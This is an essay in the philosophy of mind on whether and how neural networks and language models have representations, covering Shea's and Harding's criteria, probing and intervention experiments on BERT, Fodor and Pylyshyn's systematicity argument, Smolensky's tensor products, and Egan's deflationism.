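Ruth Millikan also bases content on function, and pays particular attention to the systems that use a state. She holds that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, because its function is to ready the body for them. Morgan reports Ramsey's objection that readying the body is no more a representational job than filtering blood. This objection concerns why a state has any content at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates that question from why a state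 has one content and not another, and says the debate has tended to concentrate on the latter.

On Nicholas Shea's fuller theory, representations are internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes to perform some task. The task is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised. A state represents a condition when its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system came to succeed at the task. The correlation must hold across a range of cases and for a single reason, so coincidences don't count.

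One of Shea's examples is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. A description of its nerves and muscles would differ for every route, but states that stand for the feeder's location and the squirrel's goal explain all the routes together. A gun has only one route from trigger to shot, so one mechanical description covers every shot. This seems the best available answer to Ramsey, because content gives a single explanation of the squirrel's behaviour where a list of causes would give a different one for each route. Ward (2026) proposes a related test, under which states that direct behaviour count as representations only if they can be decoupled from particular behaviours, so a firing pin does not qualify.

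Training resembles the learning that Shea has in mind. If an image classifier came to label photographs well because later layers relied on the unit's correlation with dogs, the unit represents dogs. If they relied on its correlation with fur, it represents fur. (Philosophers dispute whether language models have the right history to represent anything beyond text.)

Because Shea's theory ties content to history, it implies that if someone assembled a network by chance with exactly the same weights as a trained one, its states would have no task to serve, and so no content, at the moment of its creation. Yet every experiment on the two networks would give the same results. A researcher who studies only activations and weights therefore needs other information to identify the task.

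### Harding's three criteria

Harding simply stipulates the task. It consists of a set of inputs D and a measure of how good each output is. The researcher chooses a layer and divides the network there. The part up to that layer, the upstream system, turns each input s into an activation h(s), and the rest, the downstream system, turns h(s) into an output. Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations over D. The pattern represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

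- **Information:** the pattern carries information about Z.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation h(s) to misrepresent Z for its input.

The pattern meets the first criterion if a researcher can train a probe whose loss on new inputs is below some threshold. The other two criteria require interventions. If the network uses the information, the output should get worse when a researcher removes only that information from h(s). If h(s) misrepresents Z, the output should improve when a researcher corrects only that error.

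Nobody knows how the later layers decode Z. Researchers can write down every calculation the layers perform without knowing which properties those calculations concern. Harding therefore uses probes as proxies for the later layers. A proxy must decode the information successfully, and it must also be a plausible model of how the downstream system could decode it, so Harding prefers linear probes and small ones.

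For a probe g, the entropy H(g(h(s))) of its output measures how uncertain it is about the label. Suppose that an intervention replaces h(s) with a(h(s)). It removes information about Z if every proxy g for Z becomes less certain:

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

To check that nothing else has changed, Harding uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p:

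D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log₂ (p(z)/q(z))

It is zero when the two sets are the same. For every other property Y, and every proxy k for Y, the probabilities must stay almost the same:

D(k(h(s))‖k(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

Harding calls this the control condition. A correction must satisfy it too, and must also bring every proxy for Z closer to the true label probabilities p:

D(p‖g(a(h(s)))) < D(p‖g(h(s)))

Harding counts the system as using the information about Z on input s if and only if removing that information makes the output worse "in an expected way". Harding counts the activation as misrepresenting Z if and only if correcting the activation makes the output better in an expected way.

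An anonymous referee gave Harding an example that shows why the last phrase is needed. A language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Someone then tries to remove the information about whether the subject is singular. If the model now gives each word 50%, the intervention has done the expected damage. If it gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the output may be worse for the task, but the model still favors the singular verb as strongly as before, so the intervention has changed something other than number.

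### The "waltzes" example

In Harding's main example, researchers have trained BERT further to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Someone suggests that the network mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. Harding offers this only as an illustration, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose that a probe gives "waltzes" a probability of 0.9 of being a verb and 0.1 of being a noun, and that the true label is "noun". The entropy of this prediction is about 0.47 bits. Harding measures the information in a single activation by the probe's certainty, whether or not the probe is right, so this activation counts as quite informative although it points to the wrong answer. The prediction's divergence from the truth is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits.

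| Activation | Probability of "verb" | Probability of "noun" | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the truth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| After removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After correction | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Removal raises the entropy to 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. It also brings the proxy much closer to the truth, so on this sentence it partly corrects the error and might improve the judgement. Researchers looking for the harm that Use predicts should therefore test sentences the network gets right, as Harding recommends.

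One such sentence might be "Mary enjoys waltzes at weddings". Suppose that BERT gives it a 0.95 probability of being grammatical, and the proxy gives "waltzes" a 0.9 probability of being a noun. After removal, the proxy's probability falls to 0.5 and BERT's falls to 0.6, while changes of the same size in random directions make almost no difference. This would be good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information from this layer to judge the sentence. It would not show that BERT got the other sentence wrong because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. BERT might routinely use parts of speech and still fail on that sentence because "danced" rarely has an object.

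If removing the information made no difference, that could be because BERT doesn't use it, because a later layer recovers it in another way, or because the proxies missed the form in which later layers read it.

Correcting the activation tests the suggested explanation more directly. Suppose a researcher moves the activation for the original sentence towards "noun", and the model's probability that the sentence is grammatical rises from 0.2 to 0.8. By Harding's definition, the activation misrepresented "waltzes", provided the control condition holds.

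It might not hold, because the change could have pushed the activation directly towards the verdict "grammatical". Another sentence can help rule this out. In "John waltzes across the room", "waltzes" is a verb, and reading it as a noun leaves the sentence without a verb. The same push towards "noun" should therefore make BERT less likely to call this sentence grammatical. If it makes BERT more likely to, the researcher has probably changed the verdict directly, rather than the part of speech.

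If the correction had no effect on the original sentence, that would count against the explanation only at this layer. The mistake might matter at another layer, and Harding's method lets researchers test each component separately.

### Which probes can stand in for the later layers?

Harding's conditions apply to every plausible proxy, but no experiment can check every proxy. She suggests training several successful probes and treating them as a sample. Another option is to randomly set parts of a probe's input to zero during training, which makes the probe more likely to find every place where the information is stored. If a researcher misses a proxy for Z, they can wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information, because the removal left intact the form that later layers use. Missing a proxy for some other property can cause the opposite error, because an unnoticed side effect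 can look like evidence of use.

Harding applies this to iterative null space projection. A researcher trains a linear probe for a property, removes from the activations everything the probe reads, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. The method's inventors found that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property afterwards, so whether the information is really gone depends on whether the later layers could decode it nonlinearly.

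The procedure is somewhat circular, because researchers choose proxies by guessing how later layers decode a property, and then use those proxies to test whether the layers decode it. An intervention can still provide evidence against the guess. If changing an activation according to one probe alters the output as expected and changing it according to another doesn't, the first is probably the better proxy. But a negative result may be due more to the choice of proxies than to the network.

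A probe can also succeed by tracking something that correlates with the property it is meant to detect. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of the first version of Llama. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases below chance. The researchers concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that was merely correlated with truth in the training data.

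Yetman replies that a state that correlates directly with a lookalike can still carry information about the property itself. Cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns on the retina, yet the brain processes their activity as information about objects. This is a fair defence of the claim that the state carries information, but what the state represents then depends entirely on the other two criteria. To determine whether it represents truth or its lookalike, a researcher would have to vary one without the other.

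### Can a researcher change only one property?

Harding illustrates the problem with a model that has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". The model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". When a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, the model no longer prefers either verb, as expected. But if the intervention also scrambled the information about how the words depend on one another, the model might have no preference because it can no longer identify the subject, and the result would look the same.

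An invented example with two numbers shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose an activation is (2, 1). A proxy for property Z reads only the first number. A proxy for property Y adds 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second, giving a score of 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88. Setting the first number to zero removes the information about Z, but it also lowers the score for Y to 0.8 and its probability to 0.69. A researcher can keep the score for Y at 2 by changing the activation to (0, 2.5) instead, but this more than doubles the second number, which would disturb any third property that a proxy reads from it.

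An activation with four thousand numbers leaves much more room for such adjustments. But a network may encode more properties than its activations have dimensions, and then it is generally impossible to change one property without affecting the others at all.

Harding therefore requires only that the other probes' answers stay approximately the same. The removal condition is also easy to meet. In the "waltzes" example, lowering the probability of "verb" from 0.9 to 0.85 already raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.61 bits. A small change is less likely to disturb other properties, but its effect on the output will usually be small too, and so harder to distinguish from noise.

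In practice, Harding would control for the properties in plausible rival explanations, and compare the side effects with those of random interventions of the same size. She also suggests changing an activation in small steps, with a penalty for any change in the predictions of probes for other properties. Another possibility is to test only on inputs that have one of the properties without the others.

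Researchers could instead replace the activation with one from a second sentence that differs only in Z. This may seem easier, but Harding points out that it assumes the network represented Z correctly in the second sentence and represented everything else the same way in both. Researchers can't take either assumption for granted, because they often investigate a network for treating inputs differently when people can see no relevant difference.

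If two properties always occur together in the training data, it may be impossible to change one without changing the other. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which one the pattern represents. In the "waltzes" example, the two properties might be "noun" and "word in the position of an object".

### Are the criteria necessary or sufficient?

Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory, neither necessary nor sufficient, though she says that language researchers could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments.

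Ramsey's firing pin is a good reason to doubt that these criteria are sufficient. Suppose a gun's task is to fire when, and only when, someone pulls the trigger. The pin's position carries information about the trigger, and disconnecting the pin from the trigger makes the gun perform worse. If the pin slips forward when nobody has touched the trigger, holding it back prevents an accident, so the pin also passes the test for misrepresentation. Harding's reason for speaking of representation in language models is separate from the criteria. She says the models' tasks have no clear explanation without it, whereas a gun's task does. We can use the criteria to test a representational explanation, but they don't show that a system needs one.

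Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, do treat the three criteria as enough, but they change the third so that a researcher tries to cause a mistake instead of correcting one. The researcher takes information about Z from one activation and patches it into the activation for an input that lacks Z. The pattern meets the criterion if the network then becomes predictably more likely to mistake the input for one with Z.

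This version is easier to test, because researchers can create the error instead of waiting for one. But it turns the third criterion into another test of causal influence. Pushing a firing pin forward by hand makes the gun fire just as pulling the trigger would, so the pin meets this criterion too. Harding's version at least tests whether correcting the network's own errors helps.

A network may use information from one set of activations and still perform just as well without it, because it has a backup. Those activations would then fail the test for use under Harding's definition. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Preventing either one would not have saved the house, though both were causes. Researchers can run a network repeatedly on the same input, so they can disable each suspected cause separately and then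 both together.

### Yetman's version without misrepresentation

Yetman proposes four conditions that are sufficient together, and takes no position on whether they are necessary. An internal state represents a feature of the input or the world if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so the map represents only the streets.

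The list omits the possibility of error. Harding includes it partly because she wants misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman thinks accuracy and success are too loosely connected for that. For example, someone who consistently holds an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost, while a driver who stays on highways will do fine with a map on which only the highways are correct.

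These examples show that a representation can be inaccurate without causing failure. They do not show that a representation could be incapable of error, since the highway driver's map does misrepresent the side streets. Harding also says that misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse. The examples are a stronger objection to her experimental test, which defines misrepresentation by whether a correction improves the output. Correcting the side streets would not help the highway driver. Harding could reply that the side streets are irrelevant to this driver's task, but Yetman objects to making representation depend on a particular task.

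According to Yetman, a map of Toronto should explain how someone gets around the whole city, and a representation that counts as one only for a single journey explains less. This is a good reason to test a pattern on several tasks before making a general claim about it. It is a weaker reason to reject Harding's definition, because Yetman concludes that the robustness of a behaviour, which is Yetman's own condition, also depends on the task and the environment. In one study, BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another by relying on whether the second reused words from the first. This worked on common test sets but failed on sentences designed to break it.

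Yetman's larger aim is to show that language models don't always work like look-up tables, which store inputs with their outputs and can return only what has been stored. The evidence includes a network that other researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Even though they removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, the network produced legal moves 99.98% of the time on games that included the missing part. A look-up table would have had nothing to return for positions missing from that data.

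Yetman does not treat such behaviour as proof. A driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar place might have a map, but might also have tried every road or kept turning right. A researcher has to look inside the system to tell these possibilities apart. Yetman argues that the Othello network's activations meet all four conditions. A linear probe can read the board from the activations, which he takes to show that they meet the first two, and he takes interventions on them to show that they meet the other two.

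A critic could say that a language model is a look-up table that matches inputs approximately. Yetman imagines a translator that has never seen the word "kitty" but groups it with "kitten" because the two words share pairs of letters, and so gives the French word for a kitten. Yetman answers that such groups plausibly represent features of the input. If so, almost any system that generalises by grouping similar inputs has representations. Ramsey would ask what calling such a group a representation adds to the explanation that the translator compares pairs of letters.

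## The view that representations are symbols, and the alternatives to it

Ramsey found his clearest cases of representation in theories on which the mind manipulates symbols. The best known is the language of thought hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor revived in 1975. It holds that people think in a mental language, often called Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a Mentalese word for whales and another for mammals, which combine into a sentence that means that whales are mammals. Someone who believes this and also believes that Moby Dick is a whale can use those two sentences to derive a third, which means that Moby Dick is a mammal.

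Fodor's claim is about vehicles, the mental states that carry content, as well as the contents themselves. Most philosophers would agree that the content "Ann is tall and Bob is short" has parts, one of which is "Ann is tall". Fodor adds that the mental state has parts too. Whenever someone has the longer thought, part of their mental state is a token of the same Mentalese sentence they use to think only that Ann is tall.

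In the 1980s, many researchers hoped that neural networks would replace the view that representations are symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended that view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Both sides accepted that there are representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe both as "Representational Realists" and point out that network researchers of the time routinely said what each node in a model stood for.

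Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two properties. First, its representations have a combinatorial syntax, so complex ones contain simpler ones and get their content from those parts and their arrangement. Second, its processes respond to this structure, so a rule can take any expression of the form "P and Q" and produce P, however long P is. They hold that the parts of an expression correspond to physical parts of the brain or machine, and that those physical structures cause the system's behaviour. But a classical system doesn't have to store its rules explicitly or do one thing at a time.

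Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". When "A&B" appears on the classical machine's tape, the machine writes "A", which is already part of the longer expression. The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Both nodes have content, but neither is part of the other. The label "A&B" contains the letter A, but the node it labels has no meaningful parts. Changing the labels would not change the states the network goes through.

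The same caution applies to the labels that language models now write for latents. A latent labelled "Ann loves Bob" may not have any part that stands for Ann. Spreading the latent over more units wouldn't give it such a part, because even a pattern across four thousand units can be a single item with no meaningful parts.

### The argument from systematicity

People who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property of thought systematicity. They contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book, which could teach a tourist to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that most animals don't either, since it would be odd if someone could train an animal to pick the picture in which the square is larger than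 the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger.

If thoughts are Mentalese sentences, a mind that can have one of these thoughts should be able to have the other, since the same three words and the same rule of grammar produce both. If each thought is a separate node, a mind could have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of its representations, though it could be one at a lower level. Engineers can build a classical machine out of a network, much as they build one out of transistors. If the mind were built this way, the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how brain tissue implements the symbols.

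In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) argue that a network theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it with processes that respond to the parts of representations, in which case the network is at best an implementation of a language of thought.

Fodor's older argument, from productivity, starts from the claim that people could in principle think infinitely many thoughts. Critics can reply that nobody lives long enough to do so. The argument from systematicity relies only on the ordinary thoughts that people have. Some critics deny that thought is systematic, and *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the claim that it is.

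An obvious way for a network to distinguish the thought that Ann loves Bob from the thought that Bob loves Ann is to build roles into its features. The first thought would be a set of active units labelled "Ann-as-lover", "loves" and "Bob-as-beloved", and the second would be a different set. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that "Ann-as-lover" and "Ann-as-beloved" have nothing in common except their labels, so the scheme doesn't explain why a mind with one should have the other. They also object that the sets become ambiguous when there is more than one thing to represent. The set {John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates, Sally-as-patient} fits the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, but it fits the belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally equally well. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but the system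 would then need roughly as many basic features as English has sentences.

### Tensor products, worked by hand

Paul Smolensky's answer is the most developed one from the network side. In Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, the reader finds a method that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It separates a structure into roles, such as "the one who loves", and fillers, such as Ann. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To put a filler f into a role r, the network multiplies every number in f by every number in r. The resulting grid of numbers is their tensor product, f ⊗ r. The network then adds the grids for all the filled roles:

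S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

In a small example, Ann is (1, 0), Bob is (0, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0), and the role of beloved is (0, 1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. Each tensor product is a two-by-two grid.

| Pattern | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Ann as lover | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bob as beloved | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Sum: Ann loves Bob** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
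| Bob as lover | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Ann as beloved | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sum: Bob loves Ann** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Adding the vectors for Ann and Bob gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom, so a network that only added them would lose the difference between the two sentences. The tensor products preserve this difference, and the network can also recover who fills each role. To find the lover, it multiplies each row of the grid by the role vector (1, 0) and adds up the results. For "Ann loves Bob", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), or Ann. For "Bob loves Ann", the same calculation gives (0, 1), or Bob. A single layer of a network can do this because it requires only weighted sums.

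So far, each of the four numbers in the grid stands for one person in one role, much as in the feature sets that Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked. Smolensky wanted representations in which every unit could take part in representing everything. Suppose instead that Ann and the role of lover are both represented by (1, 1), and Bob and the role of beloved by (1, −1). Ann as lover is then a grid of four 1s, and Bob as beloved has 1, −1 in its top row and −1, 1 in its bottom row. Adding these grids gives "Ann loves Bob", with 2, 0 in the top row and 0, 2 in the bottom row. "Bob loves Ann" has 2, 0 in the top row and 0, −2 in the bottom row. No single number stands for Ann as lover, but the network can still recover Ann as the lover by using (½, ½) in place of (1, 0) in the calculation above.

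The method explains systematicity without requiring a separate feature for every person in every role. A network that can multiply and add its vectors for Ann, Bob and the roles of lover and beloved can represent both sentences. If it acquires a vector for Carol, it can immediately represent her in either role.

Adding grids can still make different pairs of sentences indistinguishable. The original grids for "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" add up to a grid of four 1s, and so do the grids for "Ann loves herself" and "Bob loves himself". Smolensky points out a similar problem with two-letter strings that share letters in the same positions. One remedy is to bind each whole sentence in turn to a further role, such as "first belief" or "second belief". This distinguishes the pairs, but the network now needs eight numbers instead of four, and each further level of structure multiplies the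 number again.

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* gives the impression that network researchers were not interested in structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that network researchers had already made many attempts to build them, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. This work continues. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test tensor products as a hypothesis about the internal states of current language models.

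### Why Fodor and his allies were not satisfied

The main complaint is that the pattern for a sentence doesn't contain the patterns for its parts. When someone writes "Ann loves Bob", they also write "Ann". In the second version of the example, Ann as lover is a grid of four 1s, but the grid for the whole sentence contains two 2s and two 0s. The pattern for Ann was added to the sum but isn't present in the result, and Fodor and his allies hold that something that isn't present can't cause anything. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, describes Smolensky as claiming that vectors encode classical trees and that the structure of these trees explains thought "acausally", which Fodor compares to the offer of a free lunch.

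A sum also doesn't determine which parts were added to make it. The grid with rows 2, 0 and 0, 2 could be the sum of the grids for Ann as lover and Bob as beloved, or it could equally be the sum of a grid containing only the first 2 and a grid containing only the second.

Marcello Guarini quotes a further objection from Fodor and McLaughlin that Smolensky's approach permits systematicity but doesn't guarantee it. Someone can wire a network so that it can represent "Ann loves Bob" if and only if it can represent "Bob loves Ann", but they could just as well wire it so that it can represent "Ann loves Bob" if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*.

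Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers the last two objections by looking at the specific design rather than at networks in general. A classical machine has to be built to split "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklovesJ" and "ill". A tensor product network likewise has to be built to split its sums into particular fillers and roles. Once it is built that way and has the vectors, it can't represent one of the two sentences without being able to represent the other. I would add that classical systems have no special advantage here, since a programmer can easily write one whose grammar allows only Ann in the first position.

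The complaint about missing parts is harder to answer, and Guarini largely accepts its premise. Tensor products don't contain their constituents, so a network that uses them is not running a language of thought. The dilemma fails because the network explains systematicity without implementing classical symbols. Whether that explanation is good enough depends on what one requires of a cause. If someone swaps Ann and Bob in the grid, the calculation that recovers the lover gives a different answer, so what the network does depends on who fills which role. Fodor would say that only the four numbers cause anything. But those numbers determine the answer systematically, and an account of fillers and roles explains why, while a list of the numbers does not.

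Smolensky also denied that his networks merely implement symbols. According to Guarini, implementation would require the symbolic description to predict precisely and completely what the system does, barring hardware faults, as a BASIC program does for the machine code underneath it. In Smolensky's networks, only a description of the individual units is complete, while a description in terms of fillers and roles is a useful approximation. Smolensky thought this was a strength, because a network that merely implemented a symbol system would be just as brittle as that system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* takes the other side, arguing that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that the supposed counterexamples do not refute their conclusion.

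### Spaces and maps

Other philosophers rejected the idea that representations have a sentence-like structure. In the state-space view that Paul Churchland developed in the 1980s, a representation is a point or region in a space of possible activations. A taste, for example, is a point in a space with four axes, one for each of four kinds of receptor on the tongue. Similar tastes are close together, and a concept is a region around a typical case. Andy Clark defended a related view of networks, in which the state for a concept can shift with its context. The state for coffee in a cup might differ from the state for coffee in a jar, with no common core.

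At first sight, this view fits what interpretability researchers find better than Mentalese does, since they also look for directions and regions. Fodor and Pylyshyn were unimpressed by the appeal to distance, because practically any theory of the mind gives some measure of how far apart two representations are. In a classical theory, it might be the number of steps needed to derive one from the other. A theory must give the right distances, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

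Maps are another alternative to symbols. In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way with internal maps. A map has parts, and what it represents depends on how they are arranged, but it has no obvious equivalent of "not", "or" or "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the negation of a map is not a map. Pictures lack the separable parts that sentences have. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, observe that it is harder to remove the red from a picture of a red dog than to delete "red" from the phrase "a red dog", because the same patch of the picture shows both the colour and the shape.

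Philosophers use "structural representation" for cases like maps, in which relations among the vehicles match relations among the things they represent. The internal models that Ramsey accepts are structural representations, and according to Artiga (2026), such representations are meant to answer philosophers who want to do without representations. But matching structure is easy to find, so this answer depends on saying which structure counts as representation.

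### Several formats in one network

Corey Maley and Fintan Mallory disagree about how to do that. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley argues that a map works the same way as a thermometer, but in more dimensions. The height of the liquid in a thermometer represents temperature because a higher column always means a higher temperature. Maley requires a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves an ordering or some other relation but can send several things to the same representation. A thermometer that moves in one-degree steps therefore still represents temperature, even though it shows the same height for 20.1°C and 20.3°C.

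Maley's account also distinguishes being analog from being continuous. The second hand of some watches moves in sixty distinct steps, but it is still an analog representation because its angle increases with the time.

Maley deliberately leaves open what makes something a representation. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory, who had defined structural representation by a one-to-one mapping, concedes that Maley is right to drop that requirement. But Mallory still distinguishes structural from analog representation by adding a condition about use. In an analog system, the arrangement of the vehicles mirrors the arrangement of what they represent. The system represents structurally only if some operation exploits the relations between the vehicles.

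Suppose a heating system has a thermometer in each of two rooms. If the system compares the thermometers and sends heat to the room with the lower column, it uses the fact that one column is higher than the other, which it would not do if it looked up each reading separately in a table of instructions.

Shea makes a similar distinction. When a neuron's firing rate represents a number of items, similar rates represent similar numbers. This organisation lets a system add two numbers by combining their rates, but Shea does not count it as structural representation. Another benefit, which Mallory mentions, is that a little noise in the rate causes only a small error in the number.

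Mallory finds several vehicles and formats in transformer language models. Some ways of dividing text into tokens give each word or fragment an arbitrary number. These numbers are nominal, like the numbers on football shirts, so nothing follows from one being larger than another. Directions in activation space also carry content, as do the distances between activations, which the network's attention heads can use. An attention head sets how much each word in a text affects the processing of another by calculating dot products, multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Mallory contrasts transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that compresses a text into a single vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words.

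A researcher has to look at the operation applied to the vectors as well as the vectors themselves. Suppose three words have the activations (2, 1), (2, −1) and (0, 1). The dot product of the first and second is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, and that of the first and third is 1, so the first two words seem more closely related. But an attention head applies learned weights to the vectors before comparing them. If its weights discard the first number in each vector, the dot products become −1 and 1, and the head scores the first and third words as the closer pair. The relation between the first two words is real, but this head doesn't use it.

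Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo define the format of a vehicle by the computational transformations it can undergo, not by whether it looks like a sentence or a picture. Klein, in *Transformers and the Format of Thought*, similarly defines format by the operations that a representation supports and what it guarantees about them. If these definitions are right, nobody can determine a format from activations alone. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* adds that comparisons with public representations, such as sentences and maps, can mislead researchers about internal ones, which may resemble neither.

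### Four claims that come apart

"The network represents dogs" can suggest four things about a vehicle: that it has content, that it is discrete, that it keeps its identity across contexts, and that it combines with other vehicles according to syntactic rules. The examples so far show that a vehicle can have content with or without the other three properties.

| Vehicle | Has content | Is discrete | Keeps its identity across contexts | Combines by syntax |
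|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of liquid in an ordinary thermometer | yes | no | yes | no |
| Second hand that moves in steps | yes | yes | yes | no |
| State for coffee that shifts with context | yes | no | no | no |
| Node labelled "A&B" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mentalese word | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The node is the most useful case because it lacks only syntax. It is either on or off, means the same thing each time, and has complex content, but it has no parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves insist that complex content doesn't imply a complex vehicle, which is why they needed the argument from systematicity. If content alone implied syntax, they could have stopped once their opponents agreed that networks have representations.

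Tensor products don't fit neatly into the table. Ann's filler vector is the same in both sentences, and the network combines it with others by a rule that takes roles into account, but the result does not contain her vector as a part. Guarini concludes that if minds worked this way, the language of thought hypothesis would be false, but the broader view that thinking involves mental representations could still be true.

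Having syntax also doesn't imply having content, because a program can rearrange strings of letters according to strict rules even if the strings refer to nothing.

Finding a direction that meets Harding's or Yetman's conditions for representing dogs does not show that the representation is discrete or stable, or that it has syntax. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. So does what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that a network's states break down completely into a fixed stock of atomic features.

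### The classical reply

A defender of the language of thought can accept all of this. Porot and Mandelbaum treat the hypothesis as a working one, to be judged against its rivals by how well it explains the data. They list six properties of a language of thought:

- discrete constituents
- independence of fillers from roles, so that the symbol for Abdel is the same whether he drives or is driven
- predicates that apply to arguments, as in "pigs fly"
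- logical operators such as "not" and "if"
- automatic inferences that depend on the form of thoughts
- abstract contents, such as justice

They agree that any of these can occur without the others, but claim that these tend to occur together, so finding one makes the rest more likely. They also expect a mind to contain several formats, perhaps including several languages of thought. Fodor also allowed for mental images alongside Mentalese, so finding a map or a state space in a brain does not refute the language-of-thought hypothesis.

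This reply is strongest when applied to logic. A picture of a park without rabbits can stand in for the thought that there are no rabbits in the park, but it is much harder to see what picture, map or region of activation space could stand in for the thought that if one singer cancels, then either another will perform or the concert is off. People have such thoughts and draw conclusions from them. Young children also show evidence of negation, though researchers disagree about whether it appears by 12 months or only at 17 to 19 months.

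The success of language models does not disprove Mentalese either. *What do Language Models Model?* (Klein, 2025) argues that human language depends on richer formats than the transformer design supports, and that language models are models of the text they learned from rather than of human abilities. If so, they could produce fluent sentences without showing how people produce them.

The claim that the six properties cluster is of limited use to interpretability researchers. Having content is not one of the six, so finding a direction that represents dogs does not make it more likely that the network has syntax. Finding a direction for justice might, because abstract content is one of the six. But Porot and Mandelbaum's evidence for the cluster comes from people and other animals, and a system with a different history could easily have some of the properties without the others.

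## The views that "representation" is only a way of describing, or a word to drop

Ramsey, Shea and Fodor disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, but all three assume that something does. Deflationists reject that assumption but keep the word "representation". They think researchers describe states as representing things because the description is useful, and that nothing more has to be true of the state. Eliminativists would drop the word too, at least for much of what brains and machines do.

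### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan is the best-known deflationist. *How to Think about Mental Content* starts with a device that adds. A physical system adds if someone can map its states to numbers so that entering the state for one number, and then the state for another, causes it to enter the state for their sum. If three voltages map to 2, 3 and 5, the first two must cause the third. Egan says the voltages then have mathematical content, but this requires no special relation between a voltage and the number 3.

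Egan thinks that theories of vision and movement work in the same way. David Marr's 1982 theory of vision includes a filter that calculates how quickly light intensity changes from place to place across the retinal image. Marr identified the filter by this function, which it would still compute in a world where light behaved differently. In a theory of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (20, 10) and a cup is at (50, 30), the hand has to move by (30, 20). A sailor who knows where the ship and some buried treasure lie relative to the home port can set a course with the same subtraction.

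A complete theory also needs facts about the environment. Sharp changes in light intensity usually occur at the edges of objects, so an animal whose brain computes Marr's function can find edges. In *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan argues that the function, the mechanism and these facts about the environment are enough to explain the animal's success. The claim that a state "represents an edge" is a gloss, an informal description that researchers add to the theory.

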